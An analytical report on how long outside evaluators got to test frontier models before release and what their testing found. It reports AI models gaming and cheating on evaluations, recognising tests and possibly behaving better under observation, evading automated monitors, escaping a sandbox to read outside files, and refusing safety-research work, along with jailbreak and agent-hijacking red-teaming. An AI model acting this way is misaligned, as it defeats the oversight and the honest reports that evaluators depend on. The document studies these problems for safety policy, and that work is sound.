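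METR argued that even 20 hours would not be enough to create either of the two main dangers it considered. To make researchers ten times faster, AI would have to do nearly all the engineering with very little supervision, because checking and correcting code in detail often takes more than a tenth of the time needed to write it. For rogue replication, a model would have to work reliably while people tried to stop it, and agents generally do worse in messy real settings than in METR's tests.

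The forecast held up reasonably well for GPT-5.4, which OpenAI released within the six months. METR's first estimate, which counted reward hacking as success, was just below the limit of 13 hours 25 minutes, and its corrected estimate of about 6 hours was far below it.

A forecast of a model's abilities cannot settle every question about its behaviour. METR's Codex-Max assessment did not cover general sabotage inside AI companies because a convincing answer might require working much more closely with the developer. METR (2026) was firmer in its evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, writing that ordinary pre-deployment testing cannot establish whether training is merely teaching models to evade the monitoring system.

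### Codex-Max and the late bug

METR had less time with Codex-Max than with GPT-5. It received an early checkpoint on 4 November and another on 7 November, and OpenAI answered the most critical checklist questions on 10 November, five days after METR had sent them. On 11 November METR learned that the second checkpoint was the final one. The next day OpenAI warned that a bug might have affected the results from that checkpoint and said METR should ideally rerun its evaluations.

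METR sent OpenAI a preliminary report on 14 November, two days after the warning. Except where it clearly refers to an early checkpoint, the published report uses results collected after the warning. A fault in the version given to the evaluator can use up most of the access window, even if, as OpenAI argues in its defence, near-final checkpoints are almost identical to the released model.

METR's August judgment made the short schedule more tolerable, because METR mainly had to check whether Codex-Max was the modest improvement it had already allowed for. If the new tests had shown a large jump, OpenAI would have had five days to respond before launch, only two of them full working days.

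## Claude Sonnet 4.5 to Opus 4.6, tested in about a week or less

METR received its first version of GPT-5 twenty business days before the launch. Over the next six months, Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4.5, Claude Opus 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.6, and none of the outside evaluators whose dates are public had half that long with any of them. Apollo Research ran some preliminary tests on Opus 4.6, then declined to assess the model because it thought getting a meaningful answer would take too long.

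### Three releases in a little over four months

Anthropic gave AISI an early snapshot of Sonnet 4.5 on Monday 22 September 2025 and launched the model the following Monday, according to the system card passages that miclchen collected. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) says in a footnote that AISI and Apollo, which also tested the model, both had less than a week. Anthropic described the arrangement as "fairly short notice" with a "very rapid turnaround".

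Four months after advising Anthropic against deploying an early Claude Opus 4, Apollo found that Sonnet 4.5 deceived at low rates. But Apollo was concerned that the low rates might partly reflect evaluation awareness, with the model behaving well because it had recognised the tests. The result therefore gave Anthropic little reassurance and nothing to fix. A better test would have been the useful next step, but there was no time for one.

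Opus 4.5 launched eight weeks later, on Monday 24 November. AISI began testing it on Thursday 13 November and continued for eight days. If those were calendar days, it finished on 20 November, one full working day before the launch. AISI had the model work as an assistant inside a fictional AI company and checked whether it sabotaged safety research. AISI confirmed no cases of sabotage, but the model often refused to help with safety research. The model could also tell test scenarios from real use when AISI asked it to, so AISI's result has much the same weakness as Apollo's.

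CAISI, the American institute, had one week with Opus 4.5, including at least two or three days of red-teaming, in which experts try to get dangerous help from a model. It worked on biological weapons, where Anthropic had a close decision to make about whether Opus 4.5 could raise a second-tier state's bioweapons programme to the level of a first-tier one. If it could, the model would have needed stronger protections. In an expert trial, Opus 4.5 helped participants much more than earlier models had, but the participants still made critical errors that would have ruined their protocols. Anthropic decided that the model fell short of the threshold, but admitted that the case was "less clear" than it would like.

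Anthropic attributed much of its doubt to a poor understanding of which abilities such a programme lacks, partly because the relevant information is restricted. A government evaluator may be able to improve that understanding, but probably not in three days of red-teaming.

Outside evaluators got no more time to test Opus 4.6, released on Thursday 5 February 2026. AISI had three working days. CAISI again had a week, this time to cover hacking as well as biology. Anthropic's analysis and outside testing both suggested that the model could often tell a test from real use even when it did not mention this in its written reasoning.

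According to the system card, Anthropic's own staff were also under time pressure and used Opus 4.6 itself to debug the evaluation software and analyse results. They acknowledged that a misaligned model could use such work to influence its own assessment. Anthropic could no longer rely on its benchmarks to judge whether the model could replace a junior researcher, because Opus 4.6 had roughly reached the scores that would have settled the question. It relied mainly on staff impressions and a survey of 16 employees instead.

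In February and March, Anthropic lowered several of the model's benchmark scores because an improved detector had found cheating that the original one had missed. The corrections were mostly a few tenths of a percentage point or less and had nothing to do with safety, but they came from a team with full access to the model, between 12 and 29 days after the release.

In *Claude Opus 4.6*, the blogger Mowshowitz thought that Anthropic was right to release the model under its existing level of protection, but that its process was breaking down and was not on track to get the right answer reliably for Opus 5. That seems fair, because outside testing added little to the case for releasing Opus 4.6, and on the same schedule evaluators would have had just a few days to test a more dangerous model.

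### Apollo's decision not to assess Opus 4.6

Apollo received one checkpoint of Opus 4.6 on Saturday 24 January and another on Monday 26 January, ten days before launch. That left at most eight working days, and Apollo has indicated that it had less than that for testing.

Apollo's preliminary tests found no glaring evidence of serious misalignment, but they did find high levels of evaluation awareness. Apollo concluded that it could learn little about the model's alignment without substantial further experiments, so the preliminary tests do not count as evidence either way. Because it expected those experiments to take "a significant amount of time", it decided not to provide a formal assessment. Anthropic reported this in the system card and released the model on schedule.

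Apollo could have published its rates of deception with a warning attached, as it did with Sonnet 4.5, but declining was probably the better choice. People tend to remember a low number better than the caveat next to it, and a low number may mean almost nothing if the model suspects it is being tested. Still, a missing assessment is easier to overlook than a bad one, and publishing would have given outsiders more information, including how often the model recognised the tests.

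Apollo had found no fault that Anthropic could fix. The only direct response was to give Apollo more time, which meant either delaying the launch or publishing an assessment afterward.

Anthropic also had evidence from its own alignment assessment, which drew on thousands of automated audit transcripts, internal use and a pilot with outside users. It judged that Opus 4.6 misbehaved about as rarely as Opus 4.5, though it was better at carrying out suspicious side tasks without alerting automated monitors. Five days after launch, the company published a separate report on the risk of sabotage, which METR (2026) later reviewed. Much of this evidence is broader than anything Apollo could have produced, but none of it independently tests whether the model deceives people when it thinks the situation is real.

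### Why evaluation awareness takes up time

When a model recognises a test, it may behave well only because it is being watched. To check whether it would behave well anyway, the evaluator needs runs in which the model takes the situation to be real.

The cost is easiest to see when a test finds nothing. If the model misbehaves in none of *n* independent runs, the evaluator can be about 95% confident that the true rate is below 3/*n*. After 300 clean runs, that limit is 1%. Now suppose the model recognises the test in a share *q* of the runs and always behaves well when it does. Only the remaining runs are informative, so the limit becomes

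3 / (*n*(1 − *q*)).

If *q* is 80%, only 60 of the 300 runs count and the limit rises to 5%. The evaluator would need 1,500 runs to bring the limit back to 1%.

A bigger computing budget would mostly solve that problem, but the calculation also assumes that the evaluator can tell which runs to discard, and a model can recognise a test without writing that down. The runs in which it doesn't recognise the test may also come disproportionately from scenarios that offer little reason to deceive anyone, so a low rate of deception in those runs would be weak evidence of how the model behaves when it has more reason to deceive.

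The evaluator therefore has to build scenarios that are harder to recognize as tests. This means reading the transcripts to find which details revealed the test, changing them, and running the scenario again to see whether the model still notices. Apollo had already changed the dates in its Claude Opus 4 scenarios for this reason. A more perceptive model requires more rounds of revision. After each round, the evaluator must also check that the scenario offers the same opportunity to scheme, because without one even a very realistic scenario can't test for scheming.

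If this redesign takes *D* days, the lead time shrinks from *A* − *T* to

*L* = *A* − *T* − *D*.

Apollo had at most 12 days with Opus 4.6. If running its existing tests and checking the results had taken a week, at most five days would have been left before launch for Apollo to redesign the tests and for Anthropic to respond. Apollo could do some of the redesign between releases, using older models, but it cannot know what the next model will detect until it has that model.

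Evaluators who can look inside the model have a faster method. For both Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6, Anthropic tried to suppress the internal patterns that represent the idea of being tested, then repeated some of its evaluations. If the model behaves worse with these patterns suppressed, the original result was too favourable. The check is imperfect because the intervention may miss some of the awareness or disturb something else. As Charnock and colleagues note, outside evaluators often have only black-box access, meaning they can send prompts and read the answers but cannot examine or alter the model's internal workings. They have to get the same information by building more convincing scenarios, which takes longer.

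Evaluation awareness distorts tests of ability less. A model that recognises a biology exam will usually still try to pass it, and its awareness makes the result misleading only if it deliberately underperforms. This helps explain why having only a week limits CAISI's kind of work less than Apollo's, although a short test of ability can still miss a lot for other reasons.

### The 20-business-day standard

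The European Commission's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, is a voluntary code to help developers comply with the EU's AI Act. It describes "at least 20 business days" as appropriate for most systemic risks and evaluation methods. The AEF-1 standard, also from 2025, sets minimum operating conditions for external evaluations. It describes at least 20 business days as "often necessary" when evaluators assess substantially novel systems.

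| Model | Evaluator | Time with the model | Business days |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5 | METR | From 10 July 2025, launch on 7 August | Up to 20 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | AISI | From 22 September 2025, launch on 29 September | 5 at most |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | AISI | 8 days from 13 November 2025 | About 6 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | AISI | 3 working days | 3 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | CAISI | One week | About 5 |
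| Claude Opus 4.6 | Apollo | From 24 January 2026, launch on 5 February | Fewer than 8 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | METR | 10 business days | 10 |

Neither text makes 20 days an absolute minimum. Charnock and colleagues sometimes write that the Code requires it, but the Code's wording leaves room for exceptions. Anthropic could argue under AEF-1 that Opus 4.6 was an upgrade to a ten-week-old model and hardly "substantially novel". This argument is reasonable for tests of ability, because an evaluator who knows the previous model well can concentrate on what has changed. It is weaker for Apollo, whose tests no longer worked on the new model, even if the gain in ability was modest.

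Charnock and colleagues, who give the most careful account of how extra time helps evaluators, argue that in one to three weeks evaluators can often find only obvious vulnerabilities. They can use basic prompting, public benchmarks and existing tools to get a rough idea of what the model can do. They usually cannot design new tests, adapt old ones, build the software a particular test needs or repeat failed runs. A short window lets the developer keep to its release date without tying up staff for long.

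With 20 business days or more, evaluators can do those things and repeat tests often enough for the statistics to be sound. The extra time makes them less likely to miss a dangerous ability or to report one that isn't there. Charnock and colleagues assume the number of evaluators stays the same, so a longer window means more hours of expert work. A company cannot get the same effect by hiring three times as many evaluators for a week, because many of the steps have to happen in order.

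They also describe the drawbacks for the developer, which has to supervise the evaluation for longer and may have to delay the launch. They suggest saving staff time by appointing one person to coordinate with the evaluators and by agreeing on common protocols in advance, so that nobody spends the first days negotiating terms.

They object to long testing windows partly because, if an evaluator starts 20 business days before release, later training could make the released model too different from the version tested, as happened with Claude Opus 4.

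Even with these short windows, evaluators did not always start with the final model. AISI received Sonnet 4.5 only a week before launch, but its copy was an early snapshot. Apollo received a second checkpoint of Opus 4.6 two days after the first. Starting late makes the model less likely to change during testing, but if it does change, the evaluator has little time to repeat any tests.

The objection is also weaker for dangerous abilities than for behaviour. Anthropic tested many snapshots of Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 during training, found that some were better at biology and others at hacking, and used the highest score from any of them in its final assessment. It could include outside evaluators' results from an early snapshot in the same calculation. Anthropic tested these snapshots during training, so it had versions worth testing well before it gave them to outsiders. An old snapshot is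 a poorer guide to deception, because a few more days of training can change how a model behaves while leaving its abilities much the same.

To give Apollo twenty business days before the release of Opus 4.6, Anthropic would have had to share a checkpoint by about 8 January, 16 days earlier than it did. Apollo could have discovered the evaluation awareness in the first week, spent the next two on new scenarios, and then repeated the most important ones on the final version. Three weeks may not be enough to build tests that such a model would mistake for real situations, but Apollo would have had a chance.

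A 28-day window would have been a considerable burden on Anthropic, taking up half of the 56 days between the releases of Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and more than a third of the 73 days between Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6. If the company had to hold each model finished and unchanged for that long, it would release fewer models or fall behind competitors. It could avoid holding models that long if the window began on an unfinished snapshot and ended with a short retest. Evaluators would then work alongside the company's own testers during the last month of training.

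Charnock and colleagues would also give evaluators deeper access when the stakes are higher. They think black-box access and basic information may be enough for a minor update, and would reserve the deepest access, including to the model's internals, for big jumps in ability or releases where the decision depends on the outside result. By that standard, light testing of Opus 4.6 is easier to defend, because Anthropic's decision did not depend on Apollo's testing. But a developer can avoid depending on outside results by giving evaluators too little time to reach any.

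### Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.2

METR had somewhat longer with Claude Opus 5.5, which was released on 22 September 2026. It had ten business days of access through an API, the interface software uses to send requests to a model, according to its summary for the system card (METR, 2026). That is half the European figure, but about twice what METR had with Claude 3.7 Sonnet in early 2025, when it did most of the work in a week. METR's list of published model evaluations, in *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*, includes no Claude model between the two.

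METR kept its evaluation manageable by asking only whether Opus 5.5 would dramatically accelerate AI research at Anthropic, and whether AI had already done so during the model's development. It ran five tasks, including a constrained version of a competition to train a small language model as fast as possible and a test of reasoning about conceptual arguments. METR did not try to assess the model's alignment, so it avoided much of the difficulty that had stopped Apollo.

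METR called the evaluation preliminary and stressed that it was not meant to verify whether the model complied with any threshold in Anthropic's policies. METR drafted the summary, Anthropic could edit it, and METR approved the final text. In the system card, Anthropic wrote that outside testing was consistent with its own conclusion that AI was not producing a sustained doubling of the company's pace of development. "Consistent" makes only a weak claim, which is appropriate given what METR had set out to do. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) also mentions Frontier Design as an outside tester before release.

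Access for governments became less predictable. AISI had tested Claude Opus 5's hacking abilities for Anthropic earlier in 2026 and had also tested Claude Mythos 5. But Anthropic kept the next version, Mythos 5.1, out of AISI's pre-release testing, according to eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*. Anthropic had paused some external cyber evaluations and tightened its containment after a security incident during testing, but eWeek could not establish why it treated the two models differently. Some outsiders did test Mythos 5.1, and one saw it exploit a weakness in its sandbox, the sealed test environment, to read files outside it. Anthropic rated the incident low severity.

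AISI returned to test the next release, Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, which came out on 9 November 2026. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that the two are one model with different safeguards. Fable has the stricter safeguards and is available to everyone, while organisations have to apply for Mythos. The system card has sections on testing by METR and by AISI.

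Four days before the launch, METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), a separate study of how much AI was speeding up research inside the company. METR could freely share its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help competitors. METR had negotiated the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether its own findings depended on the redacted material.

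*Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports METR's estimate as a speed-up of about 1.9 times, and possibly as much as three. Anthropic decided that the new model did not cross its threshold for automated research, and Mowshowitz objected. If the threshold was still the doubling that Anthropic had cited for Opus 5.5, and both figures measured the same thing, METR's best guess narrowly supported Anthropic's decision, but its upper estimate did not. A difference that small is hard to settle with a few more days of testing. But evaluators can gather this kind of evidence before there is a release candidate, by studying the company's pace of research.

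Evaluation awareness kept rising. For each model, Anthropic has an AI investigator examine the internal patterns behind a set of audit conversations. A second model then scores whether the audited model treated the situation as a test and let that affect a real choice. Mythos 5.2's score reached the threshold in 43% of conversations, compared with 32% for Opus 5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 36% for Opus 5.5.

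*Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), a LessWrong post, relays these figures and argues that the system card's wording makes them hard to interpret. Its more serious complaint is that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how awareness of being tested changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction. This awareness isn't a problem for an evaluator if the model behaves exactly as it otherwise would. But if it makes the model more careful, the audit scores are too good, and an outside evaluator with ten business days would have to find out by how much before using its own scores.

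## ChatGPT Agent and gpt-oss, where outside findings led to changes

On 17 July 2025, OpenAI released ChatGPT Agent, which browses the web, runs code and acts on websites where its user has logged in. On 5 August it released gpt-oss, a pair of open-weight models, which anyone can download, run and modify. In both cases outside evaluators pointed out specific defects, and OpenAI fixed many of them within days or weeks. It could fix them that quickly mainly because of what the evaluators were testing.

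### AISI's four rounds of attacks

AISI started attacking OpenAI's protections against biological misuse in May, between 7 and 11 weeks before ChatGPT Agent came out. It was looking for universal jailbreaks, each of which gets past the safeguards on many different dangerous requests. According to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI to build more secure AI systems* (2025), AISI would attack a prototype, OpenAI would strengthen the safeguards, and AISI would attack again. The two teams met about once a week.

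The first rounds used o3, an older model, with an earlier version of the safeguards, so AISI could begin before the new product was ready. Over four rounds, it found seven universal attacks that also worked on early versions of ChatGPT Agent. OpenAI had patched all seven by launch, according to its *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025). OpenAI doesn't say how long each patch took, but if the four rounds ran from May to the launch, each averaged two or three weeks, including the time AISI spent finding attacks.

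AISI had unusually good access. It could read the reasoning of the models that monitor conversations, see OpenAI's internal policy on biological misuse, switch off some protections to test others separately, and keep testing without being banned. A real attacker would have none of these advantages, so some of the attacks AISI found were less dangerous than they appear. But without that access, AISI would probably have found fewer attacks before launch.

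By the time GPT-5 came out in August, AISI had sent OpenAI more than a dozen vulnerability reports. OpenAI responded to some by retraining its classifiers and to others by changing the product or its policy enforcement. AISI also found configuration errors that let harmful inputs or outputs through without triggering the moderation system. A better classifier may not fix such errors, but correcting a setting is usually quicker than retraining a classifier.

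Each new round of testing also tested the earlier fixes. The version that OpenAI launched still needed a retest, and OpenAI wrote on launch day that it would share the updated system with AISI. GPT-5 reused some of the same filters, and AISI later found a jailbreak in it, which suggests that the seven patches had not fixed every vulnerability.

According to OpenAI, UK AISI thought the safeguards became substantially stronger. Towards the end of testing, AISI needed sophisticated techniques to find a universal attack and set off many moderation flags, which would probably have got a real attacker banned. This assessment comes through OpenAI because AISI's own statement, *How we’re working with frontier AI developers to improve model security*, is short and refers readers to the companies for details.

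### Two flaws that CAISI found after launch

CAISI also had early access to ChatGPT Agent and used it to learn how the system worked. It later tested the released product, probably in the second half of July, and found two serious vulnerabilities. These could have let a skilled attacker control the computer systems the agent could reach during a user's session and impersonate the user on other websites where they had logged in.

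CAISI first thought the two flaws were useless to attackers because other protections blocked them. After further analysis, it got around those protections by adding a technique for hijacking AI agents, and the full attack worked about half the time. An evaluator with less time might have stopped at the first judgment and reported the flaws as harmless.

CAISI told OpenAI about the flaws immediately, and OpenAI fixed them within one business day. But the findings came after release, and users may have had the vulnerable product for up to two weeks. NIST's *CAISI Works with OpenAI and Anthropic to Promote Secure AI Innovation* (2025), a statement from CAISI's parent agency, confirms that the work led to concrete security improvements. Neither OpenAI nor the NIST statement mentions a retest.

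Two other groups of outsiders tested the biological safeguards before launch.

| Outside testers | Timing relative to launch | Weakness | OpenAI's response | Retest of the fix |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AISI | From 7 to 11 weeks before | Seven universal attacks on biological safeguards | Patched all seven by launch | Yes, in later rounds; launch version still to come |
| 16 red-teamers with PhDs relevant to biosafety | Before | 16 submissions above OpenAI's risk thresholds | Patched, or judged acceptable, before launch | None reported |
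| FAR.AI | Before, 40 hours over two weeks | Three partial weaknesses in biological safeguards | No specific fix reported | None reported |
| CAISI | After, probably within two weeks | Two security flaws in the product | Fixed within one business day | None reported |

OpenAI does not say how many of the red-teamers' 16 submissions were acceptable content, so the number of real defects is uncertain. FAR.AI's three weaknesses each got past some layers of defence but not all. A broader design problem was that the safeguards relied heavily on monitoring the model while it reasoned and used tools, so an attacker who defeated that monitoring would have met much less resistance. OpenAI reports no change in response, perhaps because a redesign takes much longer than a patch. FAR.AI still found ChatGPT Agent more resistant to biological jailbreaks than the other models it had tested in a comparable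 way.

### Published weights cannot be recalled

OpenAI could repair ChatGPT Agent after launch because it runs the product itself. It can't repair copies of gpt-oss that people have already downloaded, so fixes had to be ready before publication to reach every copy. OpenAI acknowledges in its *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) that determined attackers could fine-tune the models to remove their refusals or make them more harmful, and that it could then neither add protections nor revoke access.

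OpenAI had planned to publish the weights in the week of 14 July. On 11 July its chief executive, Sam Altman, postponed the release to run more safety tests and review high-risk areas. Gizmodo quoted him as writing that once weights are out, "they can’t be pulled back". The Decoder's *OpenAI delays release of open-weight model indefinitely over safety concerns* (2025) quotes Aidan Clark of OpenAI making the same point: "This one can't be deprecated." The release came 18 to 22 days later than planned. It is unclear whether the outside reviewers contributed to the delay.

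### Reviewing the worst-case estimate

OpenAI wanted to know how dangerous an attacker could make gpt-oss-120b, the larger of the two models, so its researchers tried to make it dangerous themselves (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025, *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*). They first rewarded the model for complying with unsafe requests until it almost never refused. Then they used RL to make one version as good as possible at biology, with web browsing and specialist data, and another as good as possible at hacking, with 264 practice challenges. They assumed an attacker with strong technical skills and a computing budget in the millions of dollars who could not build such a model from scratch.

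According to OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025), few organisations outside the big AI companies could repeat this experiment, so OpenAI asked METR, SecureBio and the researcher Daniel Kang to review the method instead. It gave them a draft of the paper, details of the training data and results from a trial run on an older model, o4-mini, and they had an hour to question the researchers. SecureBio also tested the fine-tuned gpt-oss on biology.

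The review came early enough to affect the main experiments, and OpenAI took its recommendations into account when it fine-tuned gpt-oss-120b. The Frontier Model Forum considers this kind of review most valuable while developers can still refine their tests, though such a review cannot catch errors that appear only when someone runs the tests.

OpenAI limited what the reviewers could recommend. According to METR (2025), a suggestion had to concern additional tests or better ways of drawing out dangerous abilities. It also had to be relevant to catastrophic risk and feasible for OpenAI to carry out within 14 business days. METR did not assess whether OpenAI should publish the weights.

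### What OpenAI adopted and refused

The reviewers made 22 recommendations. OpenAI acted on 11, including 9 of the 12 that reviewers marked as urgent. METR made 17 of the 22 and reports that OpenAI counted nine of those 17 as adopted. METR itself counts eight as implemented and one as partly addressed.

(The totals don't quite add up. The other reviewers made five recommendations between them, but METR marked only six of its own as urgent, which leaves six urgent ones for the others. OpenAI may have grouped or labelled some of them differently.)

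OpenAI acted on half of the recommendations, which is less impressive given that its rules had already excluded anything that would take longer than 14 business days. It was also more willing to improve planned experiments than to add new ones. It implemented five of METR's seven suggestions on elicitation, but only two of the six for additional tests.

The most important changes concerned ProtocolQA, which tests whether a model can find mistakes in laboratory procedures. o3 had already beaten the expert baselines on OpenAI's three other biology tests, so METR thought ProtocolQA might largely determine whether OpenAI rated a model as "High" capability in biology. OpenAI corrected a version of the test that had overestimated performance and reran all the models on the corrected version. It also added a new test that uses procedures not available online. For gpt-oss, it trained the model on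 procedures with errors inserted by o3.

METR had asked for training data of this kind, but Wallace and colleagues write that they built the dataset because the model was furthest from expert level at this task in early experiments. OpenAI might have added it anyway. Even with the extra training, gpt-oss fell short of the experts at finding mistakes. It also scored lower than o3 on three of OpenAI's four biology tests and one point higher on the fourth. On SecureBio's tests, the two models were about level. OpenAI had rated o3 below High, and these results contributed to its decision to publish. The recommendations made the estimate more reliable, but there is no sign that they changed the decision.

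OpenAI gave public reasons for refusing the three remaining urgent recommendations:

- **Use best-of-N in every test.** In this technique a system makes several attempts and keeps the best. OpenAI had tried it in some tests and expected little from the rest. This seems reasonable, since none of the extra methods that Wallace and colleagues tried on hacking added more than four percentage points.
- **Drop ProtocolQA from the criteria for High capability.** A reviewer objected that it covers real laboratory troubleshooting imperfectly. OpenAI replied that it had no substitute for the test, and that broader changes to its criteria were out of scope for this release.
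- **Measure how well gpt-oss could fill in where closed models refuse.** OpenAI expected to learn little, because closed models rarely refuse the harmless questions that most of its tests use as stand-ins for dangerous ones. This is a weaker reason, because it shows that the tests were unsuitable for the question and leaves open whether an attacker could combine the models in this way.

METR also made an urgent request for clear criteria for rating a model as High, and OpenAI only partly met it. OpenAI first replied that it decides by weighing test results, threat models, safeguards and other evidence together. When METR raised the matter again, OpenAI said it had set internal thresholds for biology in advance, but it did not share them. OpenAI also had METR remove a reference to how the draft and the published paper differed on this point, because it treats drafts as confidential.

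### Why an ability or a disposition is harder to fix

Most of the findings OpenAI acted on concerned a specific defect in a filter, a product setting or a test procedure. OpenAI could address the defect without retraining the main model, and anyone with access could check the fix by repeating the attack or rerunning the test.

SecureBio also found that ChatGPT Agent was better than o3 at tasks that required combining many sources. On ten very hard biology questions, which SecureBio had chosen partly because o3 usually got them wrong, the agent answered four correctly and o3 averaged 1.5. The product seemed to change during testing. The agent began answering after about 15 seconds instead of carrying out long searches, and it scored below o3 on two other sets of questions. Changes like these can easily lead evaluators to underestimate an unfinished product.

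OpenAI could not patch the agent's knowledge of biology. As a precaution, it treated the launch as High capability and relied on the safeguards that AISI had been attacking. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI researcher Boaz Barak, citing both the company's evaluations and outside experts, said an agent without safeguards could "offer advice closer to a subject matter expert". OpenAI could respond in time because it had already spent more than a year working on biological risk.

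Reducing a model's ability is slow and may not work. OpenAI roughly halved several sets of biology-related text in the pretraining data for gpt-oss, but Wallace and colleagues found that the model did about as well on biology as o4-mini, whose training data did not have the same reduction. If an evaluator reports a dangerous ability a few weeks before launch, the developer can strengthen the safeguards or stop the release, but it probably cannot remove the ability in time.

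Safeguards offer little protection in an open-weight model, because users can remove them. SecureBio found that the fine-tuned gpt-oss was generally better at dangerous biology than DeepSeek R1, then the most capable open-weight model available. While OpenAI was still testing, the open-weight models Qwen 3 Thinking and Kimi K2 came out, and OpenAI found that they were competitive with gpt-oss. It concluded that publishing gpt-oss would add little risk. This conclusion depended partly on what competitors had just released, and Wallace and colleagues themselves warn that a series of small steps like this could make dangerous abilities freely available.

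A disposition, such as a tendency to deceive, is even harder to fix, as the case of Claude Opus 4 showed. It is also harder to check, because a model may behave well only when it recognises a test. OpenAI's 2026 guidance on outside evaluations covers claims about abilities and safeguards but leaves open how evaluators should test for misalignment.

### Whether the testing could have stopped a launch

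The outside evaluators may have only improved launches that OpenAI had already decided on. OpenAI asked METR how to test gpt-oss better, but didn't ask it to review whether to release the model. The limit of 14 business days also suggests that OpenAI wanted advice that fit its schedule. None of the evaluators could hold back either release, whereas in 2026 the US government got OpenAI to keep GPT-5.6 Sol to a limited preview.

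One reply is that companies pay people to attack their filters because they expect to find holes and want to fix them. Fixing seven universal jailbreaks made ChatGPT Agent safer. The work also continues after launch. *Risky Business*, by NTI, a nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological threats, praises OpenAI's monitoring and rapid response because safety requires sustained vigilance. AISI later found a universal jailbreak in GPT-5.5's protections against hacking, which supports the need for continued work.

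The tests also mattered to the release decision. Because OpenAI treated ChatGPT Agent as High capability, its framework required safeguards that sufficiently reduced the risk, and its Safety Advisory Group had to judge whether they did. If AISI had still been finding easy attacks in the fourth round, the group would have had trouble justifying approval. But OpenAI has not said how difficult an attack had to be for the safeguards to pass, and it accepted that people might find other universal jailbreaks after launch.

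The reply is fairly convincing for ChatGPT Agent, which OpenAI can keep repairing. It is weaker for gpt-oss, because publication was the one decision OpenAI could not reverse, and the reviewers did not know what result would have prevented it. OpenAI did, however, show that it was willing to delay.

OpenAI continued to invite attacks on gpt-oss after publishing the weights, through a contest with a $500,000 prize pool for finding new vulnerabilities (Weedon, 2025, *What OpenAI's Latest Red-Teaming Challenge Reveals*). The results could help businesses that build on the models add their own protections, and help OpenAI with its next open-weight release, but attackers could keep using the copies they already had.

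## GPT-5.6 Sol, held to a limited preview at the US government's request

Nearly a year after OpenAI postponed gpt-oss on its own initiative, the US government asked it to hold back GPT-5.6 Sol, its most capable model at the time. On 26 June 2026, OpenAI gave a small group of trusted partners access to Sol and two smaller models, Terra and Luna. It released all three to the public on 9 July. Outside evaluators therefore had 13 days in which their findings could still affect the general release, although people outside the company were already using the model.

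### How the preview came about

Two White House offices made the request, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). It was the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch. OpenAI had been discussing the release with officials for weeks and had shown them what Sol could do. A source told Axios that the government stepped in because Sol's capabilities were "Mythos-like", a reference to the hacking abilities of Anthropic's Mythos models. On 24 June Sam Altman discussed the model with the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, who wanted to be sure every relevant part of the government had tested and approved it.

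In *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026), OpenAI said it had agreed to the preview because it was the best route to a wide release within weeks, but objected to this kind of government process becoming the long-term default. It also gave its own reason for a phased release, that benchmarks cannot capture every way people might use a model. The government individually approved about 20 partners, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wins US clearance for a broad GPT-5.6 rollout*.

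The request was formally voluntary, but OpenAI had good reason to take it seriously. Fortune (2026) reported that earlier in June the Commerce Department had imposed export controls that forced Anthropic to cut off foreign access to two of its best models. When the press wrote in July that the government had cleared GPT-5.6 for release, a White House official told Axios that "no such permission is required or granted" (*Scoop*, 2026).

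None of these accounts mentions an outside evaluator's finding as the reason for the preview. Before the preview opened, Altman told staff he hoped to release the model a "couple of weeks later", and he did so almost exactly on that schedule. Testing during the preview could perhaps have changed that plan, but it doesn't seem to have determined the release date.

### METR's three estimates

METR published its evaluation on the day the preview opened. OpenAI had given METR the final checkpoint and a "railfree" version that had not learned to refuse requests. It had also provided the model's raw reasoning, a guide to setting up OpenAI's own agent software, and updated answers to a questionnaire about risk. METR had better access than it did with GPT-5, but the main measurement was much less useful.

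Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same agent software, either by exploiting bugs in the test environment or by using strategies that the task ruled out. In some runs, it hid exploits in its intermediate submissions to reveal information about the tests that would grade it. In another task, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

METR's estimate of the time horizon depends heavily on how it scores those runs.

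| Treatment of cheating runs | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Count them as failures (METR's usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard them | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | Beyond the range METR considers reliable |

An invented example shows why the figures differ so much. Suppose a model makes ten attempts at tasks that take a person 16 hours. It succeeds honestly in three, fails in three and reaches the correct answer by cheating in four. Its success rate is 30% if the cheating counts as failure, 50% if the evaluator discards those runs, and 70% if the cheating counts as success. The time horizon is the task length at which the model succeeds half the time, so it could be below 16 hours, exactly 16 hours or above 16 hours, depending on the method. Discarding the runs also leaves only six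 attempts to measure. For Sol, it left METR with no data on several of the long tasks that matter most at this level.

None of the treatments is clearly right. A model that cheats on a task might have been able to solve it honestly, so counting the attempt as a failure could understate its ability. Counting it as a success is worse, because finding the answer in a hidden file is no evidence that a model can do twelve hours of engineering. METR did not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement.

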